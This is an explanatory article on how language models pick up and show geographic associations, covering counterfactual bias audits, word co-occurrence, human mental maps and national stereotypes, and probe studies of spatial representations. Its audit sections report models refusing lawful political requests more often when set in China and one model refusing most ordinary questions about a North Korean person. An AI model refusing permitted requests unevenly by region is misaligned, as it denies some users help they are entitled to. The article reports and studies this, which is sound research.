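# Geographic associations in language models and the treatment of different regions

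## How a language model picks up associations with places

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from a vast collection of writing, and it picks up geographic associations along with grammar and facts. These associations are statistical links between the name of a place and a quality such as danger, wealth or honesty. A "region" here can be a country, province, city or neighbourhood. Researchers study such associations because people now ask language models where to travel or how to judge a conflict, and the name of a place may change the answer.

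In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave Mistral-Small-3.2, a model from the French company Mistral AI, two descriptions of the same crime. In each, one country's soldiers abduct about 3,500 children under 15 from another country's communities, train them brutally and force them to fight. Each description ended with a question about how international law classifies these acts. Only the roles of Armenia and Azerbaijan were switched, while the year, numbers and place names stayed the same. With Armenia as the aggressor, the model's answer covered war crimes and "other inhumane acts". With Azerbaijan as the aggressor, the answer also included a section on genocide and discussed enslavement and ethnic persecution.

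Two prompts that are identical except for the region they name form a counterfactual pair. A single pair is weak evidence that a model treats regions differently, because its long answers also vary for trivial reasons. To measure this variation, Abboud and colleagues used a second model to score how unequally two answers treated the countries, on a scale from 0 to 15. Across seven models, the average score was 2.54 when they reworded only the opening line of the prompt and 3.78 when they swapped the countries in the same scenarios. About two thirds of the apparent difference was therefore ordinary instability. In these scenarios, which involved countries in conflict or political tension, the swap added 1.24 points. For invented countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany, it added only 0.57.

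### The stages of training

A language model's parameters are a very large set of numbers that start with random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a huge body of text through the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did. It does this by minimising the average loss, where the loss for each token is −log *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave to the real next token. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.61 when *p* is 0.01, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

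The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, reward the answers that people or other models rate highly, and teach it which requests to decline. Many companies also put filters around the finished product.

A regional difference in an assistant's answers can arise at any of these stages. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote lawful, nonviolent political requests in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. The versions differed only in two city names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models refused the China version substantially more often. Chinese regulation requires providers to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. Post-training or a filter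 is therefore a plausible cause, but pretraining text is also possible, and the experiment cannot show at which stage the difference arose.

Researchers also study activations inside the network. An activation is a list of numbers that the model computes for each token and revises based on the surrounding words. The activation for "Georgia" differs depending on whether "Tbilisi" or "Atlanta" came before it. An older technique, the static word embedding, gives each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to occur near it, so the country and the American state have the same numbers.

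### What co-occurrence leaves behind

Next-token prediction can store an association that nobody wrote down as a rule. Suppose, for example, that the word "dangerous" appears in 1% of all sentences in a training collection, and that the collection covers two countries as follows.

| Invented example | Sentences that name it | Of these, with "dangerous" | Share | Multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
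| Country A | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 3 |
| Country B | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 9 |

Country A has more than three times as many "dangerous" sentences as country B. The model, however, predicts words from their context, and once the context contains the name of a country, the share is what counts. A model whose probabilities match this text will treat "dangerous" as three times as likely in a sentence about B as in one about A. The last column gives the strength of the association:

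P("dangerous" given the country) ÷ P("dangerous")

Several standard methods for computing static word embeddings work from this ratio or its logarithm.

How much people write about a place is thus separate from what they write about it, and more text about a neglected country does not by itself remove a bad association. If the collection contained twice as many sentences about B with the same mix, the share containing "dangerous" would stay at 9%. If it instead gained 1,000 sentences about B in which "dangerous" was only as common as elsewhere, the share would fall to 100 in 2,000, or 5%.

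The form of a question also determines which quantity affects the answer. A prompt that begins "Country B is" draws on the share of sentences about B that describe it as dangerous, which is higher than A's. A request to name a dangerous country draws instead on the total number of such sentences, and A has 300 to B's 90. An auditor who asks a model to list dangerous countries will therefore measure how much is written about each country as well as how dangerous it is said to be.

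Chance can also distort what a model learns about places with little text. If only 20 sentences mention a village, a single "dangerous" among them gives a share of 5%, five times the average of 1%. If the word fell at random, about 18 in every 100 such villages would have at least one. A model may also fill the gap with what it has learned about the surrounding country, and so associate a village with a reputation that no sentence about it supports.

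The example is simpler than any real model. A network uses the whole passage, so unlike a table of counts, it can distinguish "dangerous for journalists" from "no longer dangerous". The counts also reflect what people chose to write about, not whether country B is in fact dangerous, and measurements of real training text show large imbalances between countries.

Real outputs show something like this split between the amount of text about a place and its content. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) asked five models, all since superseded, for travel advice and stories, using fixed templates in which only the place changed. They compared the results with each country's income per head and with the number of times its name occurs in the Pile, a public text collection. For GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the uniqueness of the travel advice correlated more strongly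 with mentions (0.47) than with income (0.39), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Hardship in the stories correlated more strongly with income (−0.54) than with mentions (−0.20). In the other four models too, uniqueness was more closely related to mentions and hardship to income.

These are correlations, and the Pile only stands in for training data that the developers have not published. Life is also harder in poor countries, so a gloomy story may reflect real conditions as well as slanted writing.

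### From text to decisions

Even if the training text reflects country B's bad reputation, several more things have to happen before an applicant from there misses out on a job because of it.

| Link | In the invented example | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Dangerous" is unusually common in sentences about B | Counts in training collections |
| Internal encoding | The activations for B's name carry the association | Probes |
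| Stated judgment | The model gives B a low rating for safety | Rating audits |
| Decision | The model picks the applicant from A over an equal applicant from B | Controlled choices, recommendations, refusals |

Finding an association in text does not show that a model encodes it, and finding it encoded does not show that it affects the model's answers. Developers filter and reweight text before training, so a pattern in a public collection may be weaker in the data a model received. Probes, which are simple predictors trained to read a property from a model's activations, have recovered map-like information about places. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it answers. Post-training can also keep an encoded association from affecting the model's judgments, for example by teaching the model to decline when someone asks which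 nation is least honest.

The best-documented gap is between a model's judgments and its decisions. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, had six models rate people from China's 34 provincial-level regions on eight traits, then choose between candidates who differed only in region. Claude-Sonnet-5, from the American company Anthropic, gave the most even ratings but was one of the two models whose choices varied most by region. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the most uneven ratings and the least uneven choices. Part of this may come from the format, since a model choosing between two options can pick the same one every time because of a very slight preference. Even so, someone who tested only the ratings would have wrongly concluded that GLM-5.2 was the bigger risk.

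Geographic bias can change in direction as well as size. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, found that models rated places with poor living conditions lower on qualities such as intelligence and morality. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose which of two academics should receive a paper, a dataset or a CV. Claude selected the requester from the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, in about 80% of its choices. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but they do show that a decision cannot be inferred directly from a rating.

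### Comparing two rankings

Researchers often test whether one link carries over into the next by checking whether two measures put regions in the same order. They usually use the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for an identical order. The next example, also invented, compares a model's safety ratings for four countries with their order in an official safety index.

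| Country | Model's rating | Rank by model | Rank in index | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 8.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| X | 7.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 6.0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Z | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of regions. With a sum of 2 and *n* = 4, this gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A full reversal would make the sum 20 and the result −1.

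Ranks suit language models' ratings because, as Manvi and colleagues point out, a model has no fixed standard for what a rating of 8.3 means, and its ratings often bunch together. They found correlations of up to 0.89 between model ratings and measured average temperature, and of up to 0.70 between ratings on sensitive qualities and infant survival, a stand-in for living standards.

The measure does not reflect the size of the gaps between scores. If country Z had scored 5.9 instead of 2.5, the result would still be 0.8, and a model that rates four countries 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 can reach a perfect 1 while hardly distinguishing between them. Small samples can also produce high results by chance. Of the 24 possible orders of four countries, 4 score 0.8 or higher against any given ranking, so a random order would do so one time in six.

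### The region in the request and the region of the user

A conversation can involve a subject region, which is the place a request is about, and a user region, which is the place the person asking is said to come from or be in. If someone in Oslo asks whether Nairobi is safe, Nairobi is the subject region and Oslo is the user region. Either could affect the answer.

Abboud and colleagues tested the effect of the region a prompt is about (the subject region) separately from the effect of the region the user is from. Armenia and Azerbaijan were subject regions in the child-soldier scenario. In a further experiment, the user began by saying they were, for example, a law student from one of the countries involved. This often changed the wording of the analysis but seldom shifted it consistently towards the student's own country. On an index from −1 to 1, the net shift was between 0.03 and 0.12,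 and it was statistically significant for only one of the seven models.

The user region can affect requests that have no subject region. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) placed a country in a short user profile before requests that had nothing to do with geography. They gave Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, a profile for Kyrgyzstan and asked for a sentence with two R-coloured vowels. It wrote about the residents of Bishkek and a rug market. They call this effect location leakage.

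Messages between people need more care because a country mentioned in one may be linked to any of several people. The templates in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023) link the country to the sender ("I"), the recipient ("you") or a third party ("my friend"). An audit that records only the country's name would mix these cases.

### Difference and unfairness

Some answers should differ by place. *Place Matters* (2025) asked a model the same legal questions for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. These cities have different laws, so a model that gave the same answer for all three could be wrong in at least one of them. Answers about rainfall or population density should also differ by place, and they are wrong if they depart from the measured values. No measured value exists for a quality such as the morality of residents, and Manvi and colleagues consider the ideal response to be equal ratings, random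 ratings or a refusal to rate.

Many cases fall in between. Abboud and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a scenario in which one country's forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building. When Saudi Arabia attacked Yemen, the model began with the legal analysis. When the roles were reversed, it first objected that Yemen's forces lack the capacity to drop such bombs, then reached the same legal conclusions. The objection may well be accurate, but it casts doubt on the scenario for only one country, so a user who asks about that version gets a different analysis. When the prompt told models to accept all the stated facts, the measured inequality fell for three of the seven models, including Qwen. This suggests training models to accept the facts of hypothetical cases, which is a different remedy from correcting a preference for one country.

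Refusals raise the same difficulty. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone with a history of mental illness, and varied the person's nationality. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about a North Korean and 20 of 60 about an American, while two other small models refused none. The gap is too wide to dismiss as noise, but North Korea is under heavy international sanctions, so it could come from learned caution about sanctions rather than hostility to North Koreans as people. Kashif and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a comparison that isn't complicated by sanctions.

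## Human mental maps and national stereotypes

Language models learn from text written by people who have opinions about places. Geographers and social psychologists measured many of these opinions long before language models existed, by asking people where they would like to live, where places lie on the map and what other nations are like. Their results help predict which associations a model will pick up, because an opinion that many people share is likely to appear often in what they write.

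### Where people would like to live

In 1966 Peter Gould, a geographer at Pennsylvania State University, published a method for drawing mental maps. The term can mean any picture people have of the world, but Gould's maps show only how much a group would like to live in each part of a country.

Montello and Gray (2005), in *Miscommunicating With Isoline Preference Maps*, followed the same procedure with 55 students in California. Each student ranked the 48 adjoining US states as places to live, on the assumption that money, family and other ties did not matter. The answers form a table with 48 rows and 55 columns. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the pattern most of the columns have in common, reduces this table to one number *x* for each state. The researchers then stretch these numbers to a scale from 0 to 100:

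score = 100 × (*x* − lowest *x*) ÷ (highest *x* − lowest *x*)

Finally, they attach each score to the centre of its state and draw contour lines, so popular places look like mountains and unpopular ones like valleys. The choice of statistics hardly matters, since Montello and Gray found a correlation of 0.995 between these scores and each state's average rank.

These maps usually combine a view shared across the country with a preference for home. Gould's first maps used rankings from students in California, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Alabama. Most of the students ranked the West Coast high and the Deep South low, but those in Alabama ranked their own region far higher than the others did. *Mental Maps* (Gould and White, 2004), first published in 1974, describes a similar result for British school leavers, who broadly agreed that the south coast was attractive and much of the north was not,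 though each group also favored its own area.

A border can affect how desirable a place seems more than distance does. In *Mental Maps and Information Surfaces in Québec and Ontario*, Gould and Lafond (1979) asked people in the two Canadian provinces to rank 92 hexagonal areas by desirability. Sixteen-year-olds in Oshawa, Ontario, gave their own town the top score of 100, most of southern Ontario high scores, and nearly all of Québec, including Montréal, low scores. The scores from Trois-Rivières, Québec, were almost the reverse. People can move freely between the provinces, yet on the map from Bancroft, a small Ontario town, desirability dropped almost exactly at the provincial border.

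The preference for home has exceptions. Bancroft's teenagers scored their own town at 88 and the larger town of Peterborough at 100, although adults in the study again preferred their own areas. Teenagers in La Tuque, a small town in Québec, gave Toronto 88, close to the 91 they gave La Tuque.

People also rank places they know almost nothing about. Montello and Gray found that very few of their students had ever been to North Dakota, but every student who ranks the states has to put it somewhere. Montello and Gray think people in this position rely on a stereotype of the state as a whole. A ranking doesn't show which positions are guesses and which are firm opinions. It also puts states that people like equally in different positions, so Montello and Gray prefer ratings, which allow near-ties.

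The contour lines are also misleading because they add detail that the rankings do not contain. Of 26 students who looked at such a map, 25 thought it showed differences within Colorado, Florida and California, although each state had only one score. Opinions can, however, differ sharply within a state. In a ranking exercise that Dartmouth Alumni Magazine described in *the quality of life your move*, several Californians split their state near Fresno, then ranked the north 1st and the south 49th.

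### Where people think places are

People's errors about location follow a pattern too. In *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, Stevens and Coupe (1978) asked people to draw from memory the direction from one American city to another, as a line on a circle with north at the top. Most people thought that Reno, Nevada, was east of San Diego, California. Reno is actually north-west of San Diego, because the California coast slants a long way east as it runs south.

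Stevens and Coupe's explanation is that people remember which state a city is in and how the states lie relative to each other, and work out the rest, instead of storing every city's position. California is mostly west of Nevada, so they infer that any Californian city is west of any Nevadan one. *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) reports the same error for the two Portlands. Portland, Maine, is further south than Portland, Oregon, but most people placed it further north because Maine borders Canada and Oregon does not.

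Reasoning from the larger unit also affects what people think of other people. Tversky points out that we see members of one category as more alike than members of different categories, even in irrelevant ways, and that we notice more differences within our own group than within others. People also use well-known places as reference points for lesser-known ones. For example, they judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

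People's mental maps also depend on their viewpoint, even an imagined one. In an experiment that Tversky describes, people living in Michigan estimated distances between American cities while imagining themselves on either the east or the west coast. They exaggerated distances near whichever coast they imagined being on.

Maps of the whole world show whose viewpoint dominates. The geographer Thomas Saarinen led a project that collected freehand world maps from students in many countries. *The Eurocentric Nature of Mental Maps of the World* (Saarinen, 1999) reports that the students generally drew Europe in the centre, far too large and in more detail than any other continent. In an early part of this research, 80% of the students put Europe in the middle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Students' Geographic Ignorance Revealed During Drawing Test*. *World Sketch Maps* (Saarinen, 2001)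 found that the quality of a map depended mostly on what the person knew, so poor drawing is not the main reason for such results.

People tend to draw their home area too large, but this cannot fully explain Europe's size either, because the project took maps from every inhabited continent. Bailly, MacCabe and Saarinen (1995), in *Images of francophone countries and francophone images of the world*, found a similar bias towards prominent places among geography students in eight French-speaking countries. Several large, well-known countries appeared on the students' maps more often than most of the French-speaking ones.

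### Warmth and competence

Opinions about the people of a place seem to spread much as opinions about the place itself do. In 1933 the psychologists Katz and Braly found that students agreed so closely about the character of various ethnic and national groups that personal contact could not be the only cause. They concluded that such prejudice was "largely a matter of public attitude toward a race name or symbol".

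Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) quote that remark in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* and ask what the shared attitudes consist of. Their answer, the stereotype content model, is that people want to know whether any other group means well and whether it can act on its intentions. They call the first warmth, which is how friendly and trustworthy a group seems, and the second competence, which is how capable and effective it seems. A group can score high on one and low on the other, so a stereotype may be both flattering and insulting.

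| Stereotype | Perceived position of the group | Typical emotion | Example from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | High status, not competing | Admiration | One's own group, close allies |
| Warm but incompetent | Low status, not competing | Pity | Older people |
| Competent but cold | High status, competing | Envy | Rich people |
| Cold and incompetent | Low status, competing | Contempt | Welfare recipients |

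The model also predicts where a group will fall in this table. High status should make a group seem competent, because people tend to assume that success reflects ability. Competition should make it seem cold, because a group that gains at other people's expense appears to wish them harm.

Fiske and colleagues tested both predictions on 23 American social groups, with 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts. The participants rated how American society views each group, rather than giving their own opinions. When averaged across participants, ratings of status and competence correlated at 0.98 for the students and 0.97 for the other adults, and ratings of competition and warmth correlated at −0.68 and −0.53. Both relationships were weaker within individual participants' ratings, at 0.83 and 0.64 for status and competence, and −0.22 and −0.11 for competition and warmth.

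The gap arises because averaging removes individual quirks and leaves what people agree on. Training on the writing of millions of people may have a similar effect, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to a language model. The near-perfect figure for status still needs some caution, because the status and competence questions may measure nearly the same thing. The status questions covered good jobs, economic success and education, while the competence questions covered whether the group is seen as competent, confident and intelligent. Fiske and colleagues reply that holding a prestigious job is not the same as being good at it.

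### Tests on nationalities

*Social and geographical factors in the explanation of the content of European nationality stereotypes* (Linssen and Hagendoorn, 1994) had already found a similar structure in Western Europeans' views of each other, which varied along four dimensions: efficiency, emotionality, empathy and dominance. How efficient a nation seemed depended on its perceived economic development and social security, and on its location, while how emotional it seemed depended only on how far north or south it was. According to Fiske and colleagues, another team found that 37 of 58 national and ethnic stereotypes in Central and Eastern Europe were mixed, portraying a group as either competent but immoral or moral but incompetent.

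Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues (2009), in *Stereotype content model across cultures*, ran the most direct test. They asked 755 people in seven countries, mostly undergraduates, how citizens of the European Union viewed each of its then 15 members. They used a scale from 1 to 5 and excluded each nation's ratings of itself from the analysis. The countries fell into three clusters.

| Countries | Competence | Warmth |
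|---|---|---|
| Germany, United Kingdom | 4.01 | 2.73 |
| Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | 3.49 | 3.10 |
| Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Spain | 3.13 | 3.53 |

The order for warmth is exactly the reverse of the order for competence. All of the 15 countries except Belgium and Ireland had significantly different scores on the two qualities. The clusters' combined scores were almost equal, at 6.74, 6.59 and 6.66, so someone who looked only at these totals might have concluded that Europeans had no national stereotypes.

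Status predicted competence in all seven samples, with correlations from 0.63 in France to 0.87 in Spain. Competition predicted warmth much less reliably. The correlations ranged from −0.48 in Belgium to −0.02 in France, and were not statistically significant in France, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom. The results were still inconsistent after averaging over participants, with a correlation of −0.86 in Belgium but 0.04 in Germany. This is partly because of the questions, which asked about competition for limited resources while repeatedly reminding people that all these countries belonged to one community. In the three samples without a significant result, answers to the competition questions were also not very consistent with one another.

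People rated their own country only slightly higher than other countries, by an average of 0.17 points on competence and 0.12 points on warmth, and neither difference was clearly significant. The French rated France higher on both qualities than other nations did, while the Germans rated Germany lower on competence than other nations did. Participants may have shown less national pride because they were asked to report what Europeans in general think.

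Cuddy and colleagues also surveyed students in Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea about social groups in their own societies. Both predictions held there, although competition again had the weaker effect. Americans usually place their own groups in a warm and competent cluster, but none of these three samples did. The tendency to rate one's own groups highly on both warmth and competence is therefore less universal than the two dimensions themselves.

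### From stereotype to treatment

In 2007 Cuddy, Fiske and Glick extended the model from opinions to behaviour and called the result the BIAS map. They distinguish active behaviour, which takes deliberate effort for or against a group, from passive behaviour, which affects the group without being aimed at it. Warmth predicts active behaviour, so people help and protect a group that seems warm and attack or harass one that seems cold. Competence predicts passive behaviour, so people cooperate with a group that seems competent and ignore or exclude one that seems incompetent.

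Mixed stereotypes should therefore lead to mixed treatment. People help a pitied group but leave its members out when choosing colleagues or partners. They cooperate with an envied group while that is useful, and become openly hostile when relations break down. If this applies to nations, a country seen as warm but incompetent might do well in a charity appeal and badly in a competition for investment.

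The main evidence came from a representative survey of American adults, who reported how people in their society generally behave towards various groups. The survey therefore measured beliefs about treatment rather than actual treatment. Emotions such as pity and envy predicted the reported behaviour better than stereotypes did, and usually accounted for the link between stereotypes and that behaviour.

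### Whether national stereotypes are accurate

In *National character does not reflect mean personality trait levels in 49 cultures*, Terracciano and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people in 49 cultures to describe the typical member of their own culture. They then compared these descriptions with the average personality scores of actual members, based on self-descriptions and descriptions by people who knew them. People within a culture largely agreed on the stereotype, but the stereotypes did not match the measured personalities. They concluded that the stereotypes appear to be unfounded.

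Critics questioned the personality scores because people tend to judge themselves against those around them. A fairly punctual person in a very punctual country may report being average. Acquaintances in the same country would apply the same standard, so a real difference between two countries could disappear from both self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, therefore compared measures of conscientiousness, which covers being organised and hard-working, with evidence from outside questionnaires, such as walking speed, the accuracy of public clocks, the speed of postal workers and national income. These indicators correlated strongly with national stereotypes but not with people's descriptions of themselves or their acquaintances.

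*Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* (Mõttus, Allik and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people in different countries judge conscientiousness by different standards. Participants rated themselves and 30 fictional people described in short texts. If standards differed, the same fictional person should have seemed more conscientious in some countries than in others. Ratings of each fictional person were similar across countries, and correcting for the small differences hardly changed how the countries ranked on self-rated conscientiousness.

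That result weakens the critics' explanation but does not explain why the stereotypes fit the indicators. Wealth is a plausible reason. Richer countries tend to have a faster pace of life and more efficient postal services, and the stereotype content model predicts that people will see them as competent regardless. A stereotype could then match the indicators even if no one had judged character correctly. Researchers still have no measure of national character that all sides accept, so a language model that repeats a common stereotype has reproduced an opinion, and an auditor has no good grounds for marking it as correct.

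### What a system trained on text could inherit

A language model has no home, but it may still show something that looks like a preference for one. Suppose that writers everywhere agree on a basic score *s* for each place, and that each writer adds a bonus *h* for their own. The average opinion of a place across all the text is then

*s* + *w* × *h*

where *w* is the share of the text that people from that place wrote. With a bonus of 20 points, a country that produces 40% of the text gains 8 points, and one that produces 0.1% gains 0.02. Local pride from the second country is in the text but almost vanishes from the average. Real training does not simply average opinions, because a model also learns who tends to hold which view. Even so, the sum shows how one country's view of itself could come to look like a general view.

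If a model rates little-known towns by their country or province, as people do, its ratings may change sharply at borders even where the places on either side are similar. The world maps suggest that a model will have learned more about Europe than about other continents. The results on nationalities suggest that a single scale from good to bad would miss much of what it has learned, which is why researchers have begun to measure warmth and competence in models separately.

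The stereotype prediction about competence carries over to language models better than the one about coldness. High status went with perceived competence in every sample, and text about a country often mentions its wealth, so models very likely associate rich countries with competence. The prediction about coldness depends on competition, which the survey questions measured by asking whether a group's gains would hurt "people like me". But a model has no rivals and no resources to lose, so at most it can reflect the rivalries of the people who wrote its training text, which differ between countries and may partly cancel out. The link between competition and coldness was already unreliable in people, so its absence in a model would be weak evidence against the theory.

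Predictions about treatment need even more care, because in people stereotypes affect behaviour largely through emotion. A model trained on accounts of how people treat each other could reproduce that behaviour without feeling pity or envy, but it may not. The BIAS map is still a reason to test help and selection separately. A model could favour people from poorer countries when it hands out resources, as Claude did in *Need or Reputation?*, and still pass them over for a job.

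A prompt can also give a model a viewpoint it otherwise lacks, much as the people in Michigan could imagine living on a coast. If a user mentions being from Trois-Rivières, the answer may draw on what people there write about Ontario. Most towns have little such writing, and the model may instead use the town's reputation among outsiders.

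## What probes find inside models about countries and cities

People tend to estimate the location of a little-known city from its state or country, and a language model may do the same. Researchers cannot determine this from the model's answers alone, because its activations can contain information missing from its text. They therefore look for geographic information in the activations, usually with a linear probe.

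### How a linear probe works

The best-known geographic probe comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They collected the names, latitudes and longitudes of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world, and fed each name to Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. A model revises its activations in a series of steps called layers, and they saved the activation for the name's last token at every layer. In the smallest of the three models, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, *a*₁ to *a*₄₀₉₆.

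The probe predicts latitude as a weighted sum of these numbers:

predicted latitude = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*a*₄₀₉₆

Longitude has its own set of weights. The fitting method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets how strongly the second term counts. This term keeps the weights small, because a probe with thousands of free weights could otherwise fit accidents of the places in its training set. A weighted sum can do very little computing of its own, so when it works, the information must already be in the activations in an easily readable form.

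Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the weights on 80% of the places and tested them on the other 20%. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average latitude for every place, and negative for anything worse. Suppose three test cities lie at latitudes 0°, 30° and 60°, and the probe predicts 10°, 30° and 50°. The squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances from the average add up to 1,800, so R² is 0.89. Two of the three predictions are still off by about 1,100 kilometres.

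### The map in Llama-2

Probes on the three Llama-2 models scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91 on places they had not been fitted to. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A probe that can combine the numbers in nonlinear ways did only slightly better. The map was much less accurate at small scales. For schools, churches and other sites in New York City, the probe on the largest model scored only 0.36.

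Gurnee and Tegmark saw these results as evidence that models learn more than superficial statistics and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They also noted that the map might be in the probe rather than the model. If a model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn from its training places that "in Japan" means about 36° north and put every Japanese town there.

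Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned the layout, since it could instead store categories broader than countries.

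The map is also more accurate for some parts of the world than for others. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested many models of different sizes on the same places. Its probes made larger errors in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors were smaller for places in countries mentioned often in the training text, but were unrelated to the place's population. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal across countries in relative terms. *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (Faisal and Anastasopoulos, 2022) found that models' associations between countries matched the physical world surprisingly well, but better in some languages than in others.

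### The same map from word associations

If word associations alone can produce a map, finding one in a language model is weaker evidence that the model has learned anything more. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had already compared three kinds of early language model with Word2Vec, a method for computing static word embeddings, using 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. Probes on the language models were no better overall at locating cities than probes on Word2Vec, and average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres. Gurnee and Tegmark thought the language models in that study were too small.

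Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, therefore ran the comparison on the places Gurnee and Tegmark had used. For each place, he averaged the static vectors of the words in its name, so no network processed the name. Three sets of word vectors gave R² values of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59, well below Llama-2's but far above zero.

Word vectors cannot separate places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which give each place its own. These vectors are still static, but they closed most of the gap. The table shows results for the 5,984 test places that have such a vector, with latitude before longitude.

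| What the probe reads | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia on R², although their typical error is twice as large. This can happen because R² gives heavy weight to a few very large errors.

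A predictor that uses no language model and assigns each place the average position of its true country has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. This is higher than Llama-2's score, even though the predictor puts every Russian town at the same point. Llama-2's own R² rises from 0.88 to at least 0.93 when each of its predictions is replaced by its average prediction for that country. R² on a world map therefore mostly measures whether the probe identifies the right country.

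When Barenholtz trained probes with one continent left out and tested them on that continent, every probe scored below zero, whichever representation it used. With the Americas left out, the median longitude error for Llama-2 was about 150°. This is consistent with the earlier test that left out countries, where the probe could still learn from neighbouring countries.

Barenholtz also looked for ordinary words whose vectors are closer to the names of places in one direction, such as east, than in the opposite direction. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were closer to eastern places, while "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities, were closer to western ones. "Mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue" were closer to southern places. "Theorem" and "xerox" were closer to northern ones, for no clear reason. The correlations reached 0.45, but these words were picked as the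 most extreme of almost 16,000, so they are more useful as illustrations than as proof.

He then removed what the vectors share with certain groups of words. Removing country names lowered the probe's accuracy on latitude about three times as much as removing random words. Removing economic terms lowered it no more than removing random words did, so the probe apparently does not rely on wealth to locate places.

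### What the dispute is about

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how a map can arise from co-occurrence. They assume that the tendency of two place names to appear together depends only on the distance between the places:

P(*i* and *j* together) ÷ (P(*i*) × P(*j*)) = a function of the distance from *i* to *j*

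For evenly spaced places, the strongest patterns in the resulting word vectors provably change slowly from one end of the map to the other. A linear probe can combine a few such patterns into coordinates. American states are not evenly spaced, but patterns computed from distance alone still matched those in word vectors and in a large language model well.

The geometry also persists when some of the text statistics are removed. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between the names of months, and the word vectors still arranged the months in a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" are also associated with seasons. They argue that geography works in a similar way. If qualities such as danger do too, then deleting every sentence that calls a country dangerous might leave much of the association in place, because the country's name would still appear with words for wars,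 weapons and militias.

These findings explain where the map comes from, but they don't show whether a language model has more than word associations, and Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack a model of the world. The Wikipedia vectors had an unfair advantage because each place was already identified in them and the list of places also came from Wikipedia. The largest language model he tested has 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

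The disagreement is mainly about how to interpret Llama-2's remaining lead over averaged word vectors. Its predictions are much more precise, and it orders places within continents far better, with a correlation of 0.80 against 0.33 for latitude. Supporters of the world-model view can cite both results. Barenholtz replies that knowing the country alone gives 0.92 on the within-continent measure, and that richer word associations would also sort places into countries more accurately.

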